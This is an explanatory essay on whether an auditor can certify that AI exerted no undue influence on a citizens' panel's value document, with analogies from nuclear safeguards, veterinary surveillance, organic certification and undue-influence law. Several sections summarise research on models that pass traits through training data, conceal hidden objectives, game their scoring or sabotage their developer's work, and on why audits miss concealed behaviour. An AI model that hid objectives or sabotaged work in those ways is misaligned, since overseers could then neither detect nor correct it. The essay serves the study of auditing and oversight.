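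To support a certificate, the auditor has to check whether the data rule out an effect larger than the limit, using an equivalence test. With a limit of 3 points, the auditor tests separately whether the effect is above −3 and whether it is below +3, allowing a 5% risk of error in each test. The effect passes both tests if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. In the example, that interval runs from about 0.8 to 11.2 points, so the clause fails.

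The developer also wants a good chance of passing if AI really had no effect. If support is near 50%, the true difference is zero, and the chance of passing is to be 90%, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.645)² ÷ limit²

One 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of error in each test, and the other from splitting the 10% chance of failing equally between the two ends of the interval.

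| Largest effect allowed | People per group |
|---|---|
| ±10 points | about 540 |
| ±5 points | about 2,200 |
| ±3 points | about 6,000 |
| ±1 point | about 54,000 |

A limit of 3 points would therefore require about 12,000 people, twelve times the size of the panel. With 500 people in each group, even a result of exactly 55% in both would only rule out effects of more than about 5 points. Failing the test doesn't prove that the influence was undue, since the experiment may have been too small.

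A statistically significant effect can also be small enough to accept. The 1.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found after several months had a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points on their agreement scale. The interval excludes zero, but the effect would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 4 points.

The real numbers would be higher still, because the formula treats each vote as independent and people who discuss a clause together influence one another. If members meet in groups of ten and 5% of the variation in votes is between groups, the requirement rises by 45%, to about 8,700 people on each side. To test the condensing tool, the auditor would also need several sets of AI-condensed proposals and several sets condensed by hand. If all the assisted members read one AI-condensed set and all the others read one hand-condensed set, the difference may be due to the particular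 staff who did the condensing, however many people vote.

The proposed standard applies to every clause, and the revised document has 80 new ones. Even if AI had no effect, about eight of them would fail an equivalence test that each has a 90% chance of passing. To reduce these failures, the developer could plan a larger experiment or test only a few clauses that it had named in advance as the most important.

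If the evidence turns out to be too weak for reasonable assurance, the developer can't ask for limited assurance instead, because the guidance to ISAE 3000 doesn't accept a lack of sufficient evidence as a reason for that change. If there were only 1,000 members, the developer would have to recruit thousands more people for the experiment or agree on a limit of about 10 points before the experiment began. Many users would probably regard a 10-point shift in support as undue.

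## Why is it hard to certify that no undue influence occurred?

The auditor of the citizens' panel wants to certify that no undue influence occurred. Some negatives can be proved, although many people believe otherwise, and working out why helps to identify what the auditor would need.

### Proving a negative

In *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), the philosopher Steven Hales argues against the saying that you can't prove a negative. A basic law of logic, that nothing is both true and false, is itself a negative, and logicians can prove it. Anyone can also restate a positive claim as a negative one, so an auditor who proves that the board approved the text also proves that the board did not fail to approve it.

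Hales then argues that unicorns never existed. If they had, there would be evidence in the fossil record, and there is none. An auditor could argue the same way about the panel:

> If staff had used AI to draft the clauses, the network logs would show it. The logs show no such use. So staff did not use AI to draft the clauses.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is the weak one, because a drafter could have used her own phone.

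Hales thinks people who repeat the saying are really disappointed with induction, drawing general conclusions from observations. A fruitless search for Bigfoot can't make it certain that Bigfoot doesn't exist, because he might be in the next stand of trees. Observation can't make positive generalisations certain either. "All swans are white" looked safe until people found black swans in Australia.

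Some negative claims are easier to support than others. One glance can settle "there is no elephant in the boardroom" but not "there is no beetle in the boardroom", because a glance is much more likely to find an elephant if one is there. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally, although the evidence may be slight. Few animals leave fossils, so failing to find an intermediate form between two living species is only weak evidence that they don't share an ancestor.

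### What a clean audit is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on this. Let q be the chance of undue AI influence before the audit and d the detection probability. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance of undue influence after a clean result is:

q × (1 − d) ÷ [q × (1 − d) + (1 − q)]

Suppose 20 of every 100 panels like this one are subject to undue influence, and the audit catches 60% of them. It finds 12 and misses 8. The other 80 panels are sound and pass, so 8 of the 88 clean results, or about 9%, are wrong.

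| Detection probability | Chance after a clean audit, if it was 5% before | If it was 20% before | If it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |
| 60% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

An audit with a 10% chance of detecting undue influence is nearly worthless. What a reader can conclude from a clean audit also depends on how likely they thought undue influence was beforehand, and nobody knows the right starting probability for AI value-setting. A critic who starts at 50% and a customer who starts at 5% will draw different conclusions from the same clean audit. The auditor can't settle their disagreement, but could report the detection probability so that each of them can calculate an updated estimate.

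False alarms make a clean result weaker evidence that no undue influence occurred. If the 60% audit also raised an alarm about 30% of sound panels, fewer sound panels would get a clean result, and the chance of undue influence after a clean result would be 12.5% instead of 9%. If the audit raised alarms equally often whether or not there was undue influence, that chance would stay at 20%.

A second audit helps if it can catch what the first one missed. If it also has a 60% detection probability and its mistakes are unrelated to the first audit's, it would find 4.8 of the 8 remaining cases on average and lower the chance of undue influence from 9% to about 4%. If both audits have the same blind spot, the second misses all 8 and the chance stays at 9%. Hiring a different firm doesn't solve this if both firms rely on the same network logs.

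### Why auditors can vouch for company accounts

Several features of accounting help auditors support the opinion that a company's accounts are free from material misstatement. Most of these features are missing or weaker when auditors check for undue influence on an AI's values.

| What helps the auditor | In company accounts | In the panel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded records | The ledger should contain every transaction | No file contains everything that shaped 1,000 people's opinions |
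| Double entry | Each transaction appears in at least two accounts, which must balance | A change of mind leaves one vote and no matching entry |
| Outside confirmation | A bank can confirm a balance | The developer may hold the only AI logs |
| Materiality threshold | An amount of money | A size of effect, if the developer sets one in advance |
| Known types of error | Missing sales, invented sales, wrong values, wrong year | Some are known, and researchers are still finding others |

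In double-entry bookkeeping, errors leave traces. A company that invents a sale also has to record cash or a customer's debt, and the auditor can check whether the customer ever paid. The panel's records allow a similar check where drafters used a logged tool, because a paragraph in the version history should match a request in the tool's log. But when a citizen changes her mind after talking to a chatbot, her vote looks like any other.

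Outside confirmation works because a bank keeps its own records and ordinarily has no reason to lie for its customer. If drafters used another company's chatbot through a work account, the auditor could ask that company how many requests it received. But a developer of language models will probably use its own chatbot, so the auditor would be asking the company under audit to confirm its own claims.

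The materiality threshold carries over best from financial auditing, since the developer could set a limit such as 3 percentage points of support. The auditor still can't add up effects the way an accountant adds up errors. Ten errors of €5,000 total €50,000, but there is no obvious way to add a 1-point effect on a privacy clause to a 2-point effect on a medical advice clause.

To certify that no undue influence occurred, an auditor also has to know what caused the text to be written as it was. An auditor who counts the stock in a warehouse can correct the accounts without knowing who made the mistake or why. But a fair debate and a biased summary could both lead to exactly the same clause, so the auditor can't tell from the finished text which one produced it.

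### Routes that nobody listed

To rule out undue influence, the auditor needs a list of every way it could have entered. For the panel, that list already includes conversations at home, the condensing tool, first drafts and synthetic training data, but nobody can show that the list is complete.

Gaps in the list of routes limit how much even an excellent search can show. Suppose that if undue influence did occur, there is a 60% chance that it came by a listed route. A perfect search of those routes would then detect undue influence only 60% of the time, so a clean result would lower the chance that it occurred from the starting 20% to about 9%. If the search caught 95% of cases on the listed routes, a clean result would leave the chance just under 10%. Once the search is that good, the auditor would do better to spend the remaining time looking for missing routes.

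In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found a route of influence that an auditor could easily have overlooked. According to the summary by Gisler, He and Qiu in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" language model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" version of the same model on the rest. The student then picked owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. In another test, teachers with broadly harmful tendencies passed these on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

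Gisler and colleagues found that ordinary sentences could carry a trait too. Their teacher models paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, and other models checked that the meaning had not changed. A student trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the effect was still 18 points. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, weak for two, and not statistically significant for one. The researchers tested only one small model and only preferences about animals.

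These experiments are about training a model on text, so they aren't evidence that citizens pick up a condensing tool's hidden preferences by reading its summaries. They matter most at the training stage, where a model may write much of the data for its successor. An auditor could read every training example, find nothing objectionable, and still not know what the new model had learned from them. Gisler and colleagues think that tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly may still work. The developer would need to record which model produced the data from the start.

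Later work adds to the list of things to check:

- *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through successive generations of models. Where a trait reached the first student, it faded slowly but remained present, so an auditor can't assume that an old influence has washed out.
- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a trait related to the teacher's own. An auditor who tests only for the suspected trait could miss it.
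- *A balloon effect* (2026) reports that closing one channel did not detectably reduce the transfer.

The evidence is strongest when the teacher and student are the same model. Cloud's attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed, although later researchers report some success with natural language. A developer may therefore face less of this risk if its new model has a different origin from the model that wrote its training data.

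### How good is the search?

The calculation requires a detection probability, which nobody has measured for the panel. The closest evidence comes from auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden problem and test whether auditors can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, a form of gaming the way it was scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the fourth team could use the model only through an API, the interface that lets outside software send it requests, whereas a successful team also had the model's weights and training data.

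The auditor's access is one of the most important facts for readers of a report that found no undue influence. Finding nothing is weaker evidence if the auditor could only ask the model questions than if the auditor could also search its training data.

With only four teams, three successes can't establish a detection probability of 75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, even if we ignore the teams' unequal access. With that range, the panel calculation puts the probability of undue influence after a clean audit anywhere from 0.2% to 17%. The game also gives no false alarm rate, because its only model did have a hidden objective.

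More games with human auditors would narrow the interval only slowly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and that there are too few expert auditors for meaningful statistics. AI agents, however, can start the same game afresh many times. On the Marks game, Anthropic's agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so these figures may be unrepresentative.

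Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. The agent could make ten guesses after each investigation, and succeeded if any was correct. Its success rate, averaged over the tools it was given, depended on how the researchers had trained the models, and ranged from 51% on the easiest group to 22% on the hardest. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable one might do better. But an auditor investigating a real model doesn't know which group that model resembles.

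Giving auditors more access to a model doesn't always help. In the AuditBench tests, tools that read the model's internal workings did worse overall than the best tools that only prompted it. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, data and computing power. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported a false response from its model. Data and computing power mattered more for estimating how differently a model treated two groups. More access sometimes didn't help an auditor detect kinds of lies it had not been trained on.

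Not knowing the detection probability also limits how much assurance repeated audits can provide. Suppose a method is equally likely to have a detection probability of 95% or 10%. One clean audit lowers the chance of undue influence from 20% to about 11%. Ten clean audits lower it only to about 4%, even if each has a fresh chance of finding the problem, because a poor method could easily miss it ten times. If the detection probability were known to be the average of the two, ten clean audits would lower the chance to less than 0.02%. After the first few clean results, testing the method is more useful than repeating the audit.

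For the panel, the auditor could run practice consultations in which a separate team plants cases of undue AI influence. Under the sampling rule used for comments, the auditor would have to find all of 59 planted cases to claim a detection probability above 95% with 95% confidence. The claim would hold only for cases like the planted ones.

### No untouched public

The panel's auditor has no group of citizens whose opinions AI has never affected to compare the panel with, whereas a vet who certifies that a herd is free of a disease knows what an uninfected animal looks like.

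The randomised experiment with AI-condensed and hand-condensed proposals can't detect influence that chatbots had before it began. If chatbots had already raised everyone's support for a clause by 10 points, both groups would share the increase, so it would add nothing to the difference between them. The experiment would correctly measure only what the tool added on the day.

People who have never used a chatbot aren't a good comparison group. They probably differ from users in age, work and attitude to technology, and they still read articles and talk to colleagues whose views may have been influenced by AI. Surveys from before chatbots avoid that problem, but opinions change over several years for many reasons. Abdulhai and colleagues could use student essays from 2021 as a baseline because a finished text, unlike a voter's opinions, stays the same.

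For many clauses, it isn't even clear what people would have thought without influence. Before using a chatbot, few people had a settled view on whether it should volunteer its opinions less often, and citizens with no exposure to chatbots would know little about what they were setting rules for. The auditor can choose a starting date, such as the day the developer recruited the panel, and look for influence after it, but the conclusion would not cover beliefs the members already held by then.

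### A decision that happens once

The panel also adopts its document only once. Random assignment within the panel can estimate AI's average effect on votes, but the members talk to each other, and a remark in one discussion might change the outcome. To see what the panel would have decided without AI, the auditor would have to rerun the panel with the same people, who would remember the first time.

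A second panel of different people might disagree with the first by chance. Suppose 51% of the public supports a clause, and two panels of 1,000 randomly chosen citizens vote on it without any AI. They will reach opposite decisions about four times in ten. So an auditor learns very little about the AI's influence when a panel that used AI disagrees with one that didn't.

Comparing many panels would give a better answer. If AI raised the share of panels adopting a clause from 50% to 70%, an experiment would need about 90 panels with AI and 90 without, or 180,000 citizens, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Even then, the result would describe panels in general and wouldn't establish whether AI changed this particular panel's decision.

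Investigators can sometimes prove that AI influenced a particular decision. For example, a drafter's log might show that she copied a clause from a model's answer after the panel had voted for something else. One such entry would refute the claim that no undue influence occurred, but a log without one supports the claim only to the extent that the log would have recorded the influence.

### When someone may be hiding it

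A person who broke the drafting rule might try to hide it from the auditor, and a model trained to conceal an objective might also evade detection. The probability of detection then depends on what the person or model does to avoid it, as well as on the audit. A detection rate measured on accidental errors, such as miscounted comments, may therefore be far too high for deliberate cases.

Concealment also changes which problems remain after a clean audit. Suppose 200 of 1,000 panels have undue influence, through carelessness in 180 cases and on purpose in 20. An audit catches 80% of the careless cases but only 20% of the deliberate ones. It misses 36 careless and 16 deliberate cases, so 52 of the 852 clean results are wrong. The overall risk has fallen from 20% to about 6%, but deliberate cases now make up 31% of those remaining, up from 10%. A clean result is therefore much less reassuring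 about deliberate interference than the overall figure suggests.

In theory, an auditor could detect deception by a model by examining its internal workings, since honest and deceptive behaviour should arise from different computations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says such methods are very far from providing the confidence that assurance would need. Deception by companies is also hard to rule out. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they think the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

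A clean audit should normally lower the suspicion of undue influence. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* recalls a congressional hearing in February 1942 at which a questioner told Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, that there had been no sabotage by Japanese-Americans. Warren replied that this lack was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". If sabotage would have strengthened his suspicion, its absence should have weakened it, at least a little. The same reasoning applies to audits. In the 60% example, there is a 12% chance of an alarm, which would raise the probability of undue influence from 20% to 100%. The other 88% of the time, the result is clean and must lower the probability to 9%, because the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%. A clean result can raise suspicion only if it is more likely with undue influence than without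 it, and the auditor would need specific evidence for that, such as 150 comparison notes with identical wording.

### Could an auditor certify something narrower?

Most of these obstacles come from the breadth of the claim. An auditor could replace it with negative claims that each have a definite set of records, for example:

- No clause in the final text lacks a named author in the drafting log.
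- No drafter used the developer's own models through a work account between the vote and the board's approval.
- No 100 ballots under AI control could have changed the result on any of these 111 proposals.

The first two need complete and reliable logs, and the third can be calculated from the vote count. None of them requires a public that has not been influenced or a second panel.

Anthropic researchers have tested whether auditors can establish a narrower negative claim, that a model is not a saboteur. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded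 clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations but lost it when summarising thousands of them.

The result is modest evidence that such an audit would notice a model that was openly sabotaging the company. Finding three out of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection probability as low as 37%, and Treutlein and colleagues leave concealed sabotage to future work. The auditor identified the harmless models by putting the chance that they were saboteurs below 50%. That threshold was enough to win the game but would be far too high for a certificate.

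I'd be wary of nothing in the list of narrow claims except who chooses it.

A developer that picks its own claims will pick ones it expects to pass, and could leave out the condensing tool. Before the auditor starts work, people outside the company, such as panel members, should therefore help decide which routes the claims cover.

Narrow claims also don't establish the broad one, even when taken together. An auditor could be right about the drafting log, the work accounts and the ballots even if the condensing tool had kept a popular proposal off the ballot. The reply is therefore good advice about what to certify, but it doesn't show that an auditor can certify the values as free of undue AI influence. A reader who wants that assurance still has to judge how much influence could have come through routes the narrow claims don't cover.

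## How do other fields certify that something is absent?

People in other fields also have to decide how far a few narrow findings support a broad claim of absence. Nuclear inspectors have to say whether a country is hiding uranium, and vets have to say whether a country is free of a disease. Organic certifiers vouch that a farmer avoided banned pesticides, and lawyers sometimes vouch that nobody pressured a client into making a gift. None of them can check everything, so in each field they have settled on a claim they are willing to make, usually narrower than the one the public hears.

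### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully. For most of them, it draws one of two conclusions each year. The weaker one, as worded in its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), is that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The stronger one, which the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

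The IAEA can draw a narrower or a broader conclusion about a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. For either one, the country normally sends the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and keeps it up to date, and inspectors check the list against what they find. For the narrower conclusion, they must find no sign that anyone has diverted declared material or secretly produced more at a declared site. For the broader conclusion, they must also find no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

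Until 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the facilities that countries had declared but did not look for undeclared material elsewhere. That year, the IAEA discovered that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme despite having a comprehensive agreement and regular inspections.

The IAEA already had the legal authority to look beyond what a country reported. When countries negotiated the standard agreement, they rejected a proposal to confine inspections to reported material. But inspectors had few routine ways of using that authority, so in May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a country can adopt in addition to its agreement. The country then has to report on things like uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples there.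 The IAEA says that without these measures it cannot "provide credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities".

A country that has adopted the protocol gets the broader conclusion only after the IAEA has compared the country's reports with its inspectors' findings and with outside information, such as open sources. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must also have dealt with any anomalies or inconsistencies. While that evaluation continues, the country gets only the weaker conclusion.

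| Agreements in force | Conclusion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All material stayed in peaceful use | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| The same, evaluation unfinished | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | 62 | 61 | 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | 45 | 31 | 32 |

The 2024 country counts come from the IAEA, and the 2025 counts come from the Egyptian news site El Balad's summary of the agency's latest statement. The broader conclusion was once much rarer. *The IAEAs Safeguards Statement for 2000*, an extract published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), contains a separate finding for only seven countries.

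The fall from 45 to 31 has more to do with missing paperwork than with evidence of nuclear weapons. Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most of the reporting and inspection rules, and the original version doesn't require an initial list of their nuclear material. In its statement for 2023, the IAEA warned that it would stop drawing conclusions about countries that still used the original version, of which there were 11 in 2025. Most of them probably have nothing to hide, but the IAEA has no declaration to check. A developer that says it used no AI, and therefore kept no register of AI tools, would put its auditor in the same position.

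The IAEA's findings resemble limited assurance, since it reports that it "found no indication" of various things. It then draws a positive conclusion from those findings, without stating its confidence as a percentage. Readers have to judge the strength of the conclusion by how much access the IAEA had.

The weaker conclusion can be correct and still leave out what readers care about most. The IAEA thinks it very likely that a building destroyed in Syria in 2007 was a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria has no Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA's 2023 finding of peaceful use covered only its declared material, as it did for 44 other countries. That finding can be true even if the building was a reactor, because Syria never declared it.

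If inspectors lose access to the declared material as well, they can't support even the weaker conclusion. In January, the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without reports on its affected facilities, and access to verify them, it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. In June, France, Germany, the UK and the US said in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

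An auditor of the citizens' panel could copy the two-level conclusion by reporting separately on the AI tools the developer declared and on all AI use. For the second conclusion, the auditor would need access to network logs, suppliers' records and perhaps drafters' own devices. Nuclear inspectors can also look for physical evidence. In Iran, they found man-made uranium particles at places the country had not declared, and satellites can see some of the mines, factories and large buildings needed to make nuclear material. A drafter can copy a paragraph from a chatbot on a phone in a few seconds without leaving physical evidence of this kind.

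### Freedom from animal disease

Vets can quantify a claim of absence. To show that a country's cattle are free of a disease, they usually test a sample of herds. A sample can't rule out a single infected animal, so they choose a design prevalence, the level of infection that the survey must be able to detect. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* gives a design prevalence of 0.2% of herds for two viral diseases of cattle. In a country with 40,000 herds, that would be 80 infected herds.

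The survey also depends on the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects the disease in a herd that has it. Suppose the sensitivity is 80%. If 0.2% of herds are infected, the chance that a randomly chosen herd tests positive is:

0.2% × 80% = 0.16%

Using 0.16% in the sampling formula applied earlier to comments, the vets need to test 1,871 herds for 95% confidence, compared with 1,497 if the test were perfect. If all 1,871 test negative, they can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of herds are infected, although the public hears that the country is "free from disease".

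That shortcut is more reasonable for a contagious disease than it sounds, because an infection is unlikely to stay in three herds for long. It will usually spread until it passes the design prevalence, and the next survey will then probably find it. A slanted clause in a value document doesn't spread to other clauses. An influence small enough to escape the first audit could stay that small and escape every later one, so an auditor can't use the vets' reason for tolerating anything below the threshold.

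### Combining several sources of evidence

Besides surveys, countries use farmers' reports of sick animals and inspections of carcasses in slaughterhouses. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) describes a way to combine this evidence using a scenario tree, a diagram of the events that must happen before anyone detects an infected herd. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* calls scenario trees the current reference method.

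Suppose a farmer with an infected herd has a 50% chance of noticing the signs, then a 60% chance of calling a vet. The vet has a 70% chance of taking a sample, and the laboratory test has a 90% chance of coming back positive. The chance that reporting detects this herd is:

50% × 60% × 70% × 90% ≈ 19%

With five infected herds, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.81⁵, or about 65%. If slaughterhouse inspections independently have a 50% chance of finding the disease, the chance that at least one of the two methods finds it is about 82%. Martin and colleagues also allow for evidence that is not independent, which matters if the same overworked vet handles both.

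The tree also helps vets choose where to sample. The cattle study lists being near the border as a risk factor, and 10% of herds are near it. If these herds were five times as likely to be infected as other herds, then with a perfect test, a survey of border herds alone would need only about 420 tests instead of 1,497. But if border herds were no riskier, those 420 tests would have only a 57% chance of finding the disease at its design prevalence.

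An auditor could draw a similar tree for forbidden AI drafting. There might be a 70% chance that a drafter who breaks the rule does so on the company's network, a 90% chance that the log survives, and an 80% chance that the auditor recognises the entry. Multiplying these gives a detection probability of about 50%, and the tree shows that collecting more logs would do little to detect drafting on personal phones. These percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, auditors would first have to run practice audits with planted cases, just as vets estimate a test's sensitivity by trying it on animals known to be infected.

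### Confidence that wears off

A negative survey is also weak evidence about next year, because an infected cow can arrive the next day. *Application of techniques for the quantitative analysis of complex surveillance systems* (Cameron and Martin, 2011) describes estimating the probability of freedom from infection cumulatively as surveillance continues, which means accounting for new introductions as well as new test results.

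Say that before the survey there was a 50% chance that the country was infected at or above the design prevalence. A clean survey with 95% sensitivity raises the probability of freedom from 50% to about 95%. If there is a 2% chance each year that the disease arrives, the probability of freedom after n years without more testing is:

95.2% × 0.98ⁿ

A modest yearly survey stops the decline. The last column of the table assumes a survey that would detect the disease, if present, only half the time, and that finds none in any year.

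| Years since the large survey | No further testing | A clean yearly survey with 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 97% |
| 5 | 86% | 98% |
| 10 | 78% | 98% |

The calculation assumes that a newly introduced disease has reached the design prevalence by the next survey, and that the surveys produce no false positives.

In January 2025, Germany found foot-and-mouth disease in water buffalo near Berlin, its first outbreak since 1988, and lost its official disease-free status. All its earlier declarations that it was free of the disease could still have been correct. In value-setting, the equivalent of a new infection would arrive with events such as a supplier replacing the model behind the condensing tool or a developer starting another training run. An auditor who certifies the March version of a tool can therefore say very little about the June version.

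### Organic food

The US organic label certifies how a farmer produced food, not that the food is free of pesticide. A certifier reviews the farmer's plan and records, inspects the farm, and supplements these checks with some laboratory tests.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, organic certifiers must take samples each year from at least 5% of the operations they certify. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a tolerance, or highest legal residue, for a pesticide in food. If a test finds a prohibited substance at more than 5% of its tolerance, nobody may sell the product as organic. If the tolerance is 2 parts per million, for instance, the organic limit is 0.1 parts per million.

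When a residue result is between 5% and 100% of the tolerance, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) instructs the certifier to notify the farmer that the product may not be sold as organic, work out why the residue is there, and issue a notice of noncompliance. If the result is above the tolerance, the certifier must also alert the federal health agency. In a USDA pilot study of 571 organic produce samples from 2010 and 2011, 57% had no detectable residue, 39% had residues within the organic limit, and 4% exceeded it.

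Many of those small residues may have nothing to do with what the farmer did, because pesticide drifts over from neighbouring fields and stays in soil for years. A recommendation published on the USDA website explains that, under the law behind the label, a product therefore loses the label only if someone applied a prohibited substance on purpose or if its residue is greater than unavoidable contamination would explain. The recommendation proposes clearer regulations, so that deliberate use disqualifies a product however little residue remains.

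This is probably the four fields' most useful idea for value-setting. Citizens who have talked to chatbots for years already carry some AI influence, much as soil can already contain some pesticide, so a standard that allowed none would fail every panel. The developer could tolerate this background influence up to a limit and still treat forbidden AI drafting as a breach, even if the drafting changed nothing.

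The residue test has no good equivalent for a written clause. Even in farming, it covers only part of the claim. A laboratory finds only the substances it looks for, so a farmer who spread a banned synthetic fertiliser could pass a pesticide test. If certifiers chose farms at random and tested 5% a year, a given farm would have a 60% chance of going ten years without a test.

A dishonest seller can exploit both gaps. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold ordinary grain as organic from 2010 to 2017 in a fraud worth more than $100 million. A US court sentenced him in 2019 to over ten years in prison. He had some certified fields, which made his sales look plausible. To catch this kind of fraud, a certifier can compare the tonnes sold with what the certified fields could have grown, which is similar to comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implants.

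### Undue influence in English law

Courts face a problem closer to the auditor's, because undue influence happens in private and the victim may not recognise it. A person who wants an English court to cancel a transaction doesn't always have to prove what happened. If she shows that she trusted someone with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation, the court can infer undue influence unless the other side produces evidence against it.

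In the usual dispute, a wife mortgages the family home to guarantee her husband's business debts. The business fails, the bank tries to take the house, and she says her husband pressured her into signing. The bank didn't witness what happened between the couple. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight such appeals together and set out what a bank should do to protect itself.

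The Court of Appeal had wanted something like outcome assurance. The Law Gazette's *Lords reduce the duty to wives* reports that the court had required the wife's solicitor to be satisfied that the husband had not used undue influence, which meant looking into the state of the business and the marriage. The House of Lords rejected this. Mondaq's *For richer for poorer until debt do us part* reports that the Lords considered it neither desirable nor practicable to make banks discover undue influence themselves or obtain a solicitor's confirmation that there was none.

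The judges replaced it with a procedure. The bank writes to the wife directly, asks which solicitor she wants, and sends that solicitor the financial details. The solicitor meets her without her husband, explains the documents and the risk, and makes clear that she has a choice. The solicitor then confirms to the bank in writing that he has "fully explained to her the nature of the documents". According to a case digest in Estates Gazette, unless there are special facts, the solicitor's duty is to try to make sure she understands the transaction and its effect.

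So the solicitor certifies that the advice was given, but doesn't certify that influence was absent. The judges pointed out that someone can understand a transaction completely and still be acting under another person's influence. A wife who understands every word of the mortgage may sign because she is afraid of what will happen at home if she doesn't.

The Law Society's *Undue influence* warns solicitors that proper guidance is likely to take several chargeable hours. But the solicitor's confirmation mainly protects the bank. In a later case reported by Estates Gazette, a customer lost her appeal because the bank was entitled to rely on her solicitor's confirmation, even though the standard form "was not well worded". A certificate of this kind lets the bank proceed, and it may weaken the case of a customer who was under pressure.

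A bank has to investigate a loan only when the circumstances put it "on inquiry". In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc*, the UK Supreme Court applied this to joint loans where more than a trivial part of the money pays off one partner's own debts. The threshold determines when the bank must take precautions, not how much influence is acceptable.

### California's certificate

California asks a lawyer to certify the result. Its law presumes fraud or undue influence behind certain gifts, such as one that a dependent adult leaves to a paid carer. Under Probate Code section 21384, the presumption doesn't apply if an independent attorney talks to the giver without any heir or beneficiary present, explains the consequences, tries to determine whether the gift results from either, and signs a certificate concluding that the gift is "not the product of fraud or undue influence".

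| | *Etridge* | Section 21384 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The wife's solicitor | An independent attorney |
| What the lawyer does | Explains the documents, risks and choice | Counsels the giver and tries to detect fraud or undue influence |
| What the lawyer certifies | That the explanation took place | That the gift is not the product of fraud or undue influence |
| Main effect | The bank can normally enforce the mortgage | The presumption against the gift no longer applies |

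The attorney can reach that conclusion because the question involves only one giver, one particular gift and one named person under suspicion, and the attorney can speak to the giver alone. The panel has 1,000 members and 80 new clauses. Its auditor could interview members without the developer's staff present, but can't remove the influence of what chatbots have already taught them.

California law is unusually strict about the certifying attorney's independence. Section 21370 of the Probate Code bars the attorney from having any legal, business, financial, professional or personal relationship with the beneficiary. The code also bars an attorney from certifying a document he drafted, unless the gift is to a carer. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer would fail the first test if the developer counted as the beneficiary of its own value document.

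The certificate is still only a lawyer's opinion after a conversation, and the law doesn't require evidence of how often such opinions are right. It also doesn't prevent a legal challenge. In *Estate of Winans*, a California Court of Appeal case, a man signed a new will barely a month before he died. People left out of it challenged both the gift to his carer and the certificate of independent review, which was made under an earlier version of the law. Buchalter's *Better late than never but never late is better* reports that attorneys quite often complete the certificate after the client has signed the document. If that makes the certificate invalid, the presumption returns and the gift may fail.

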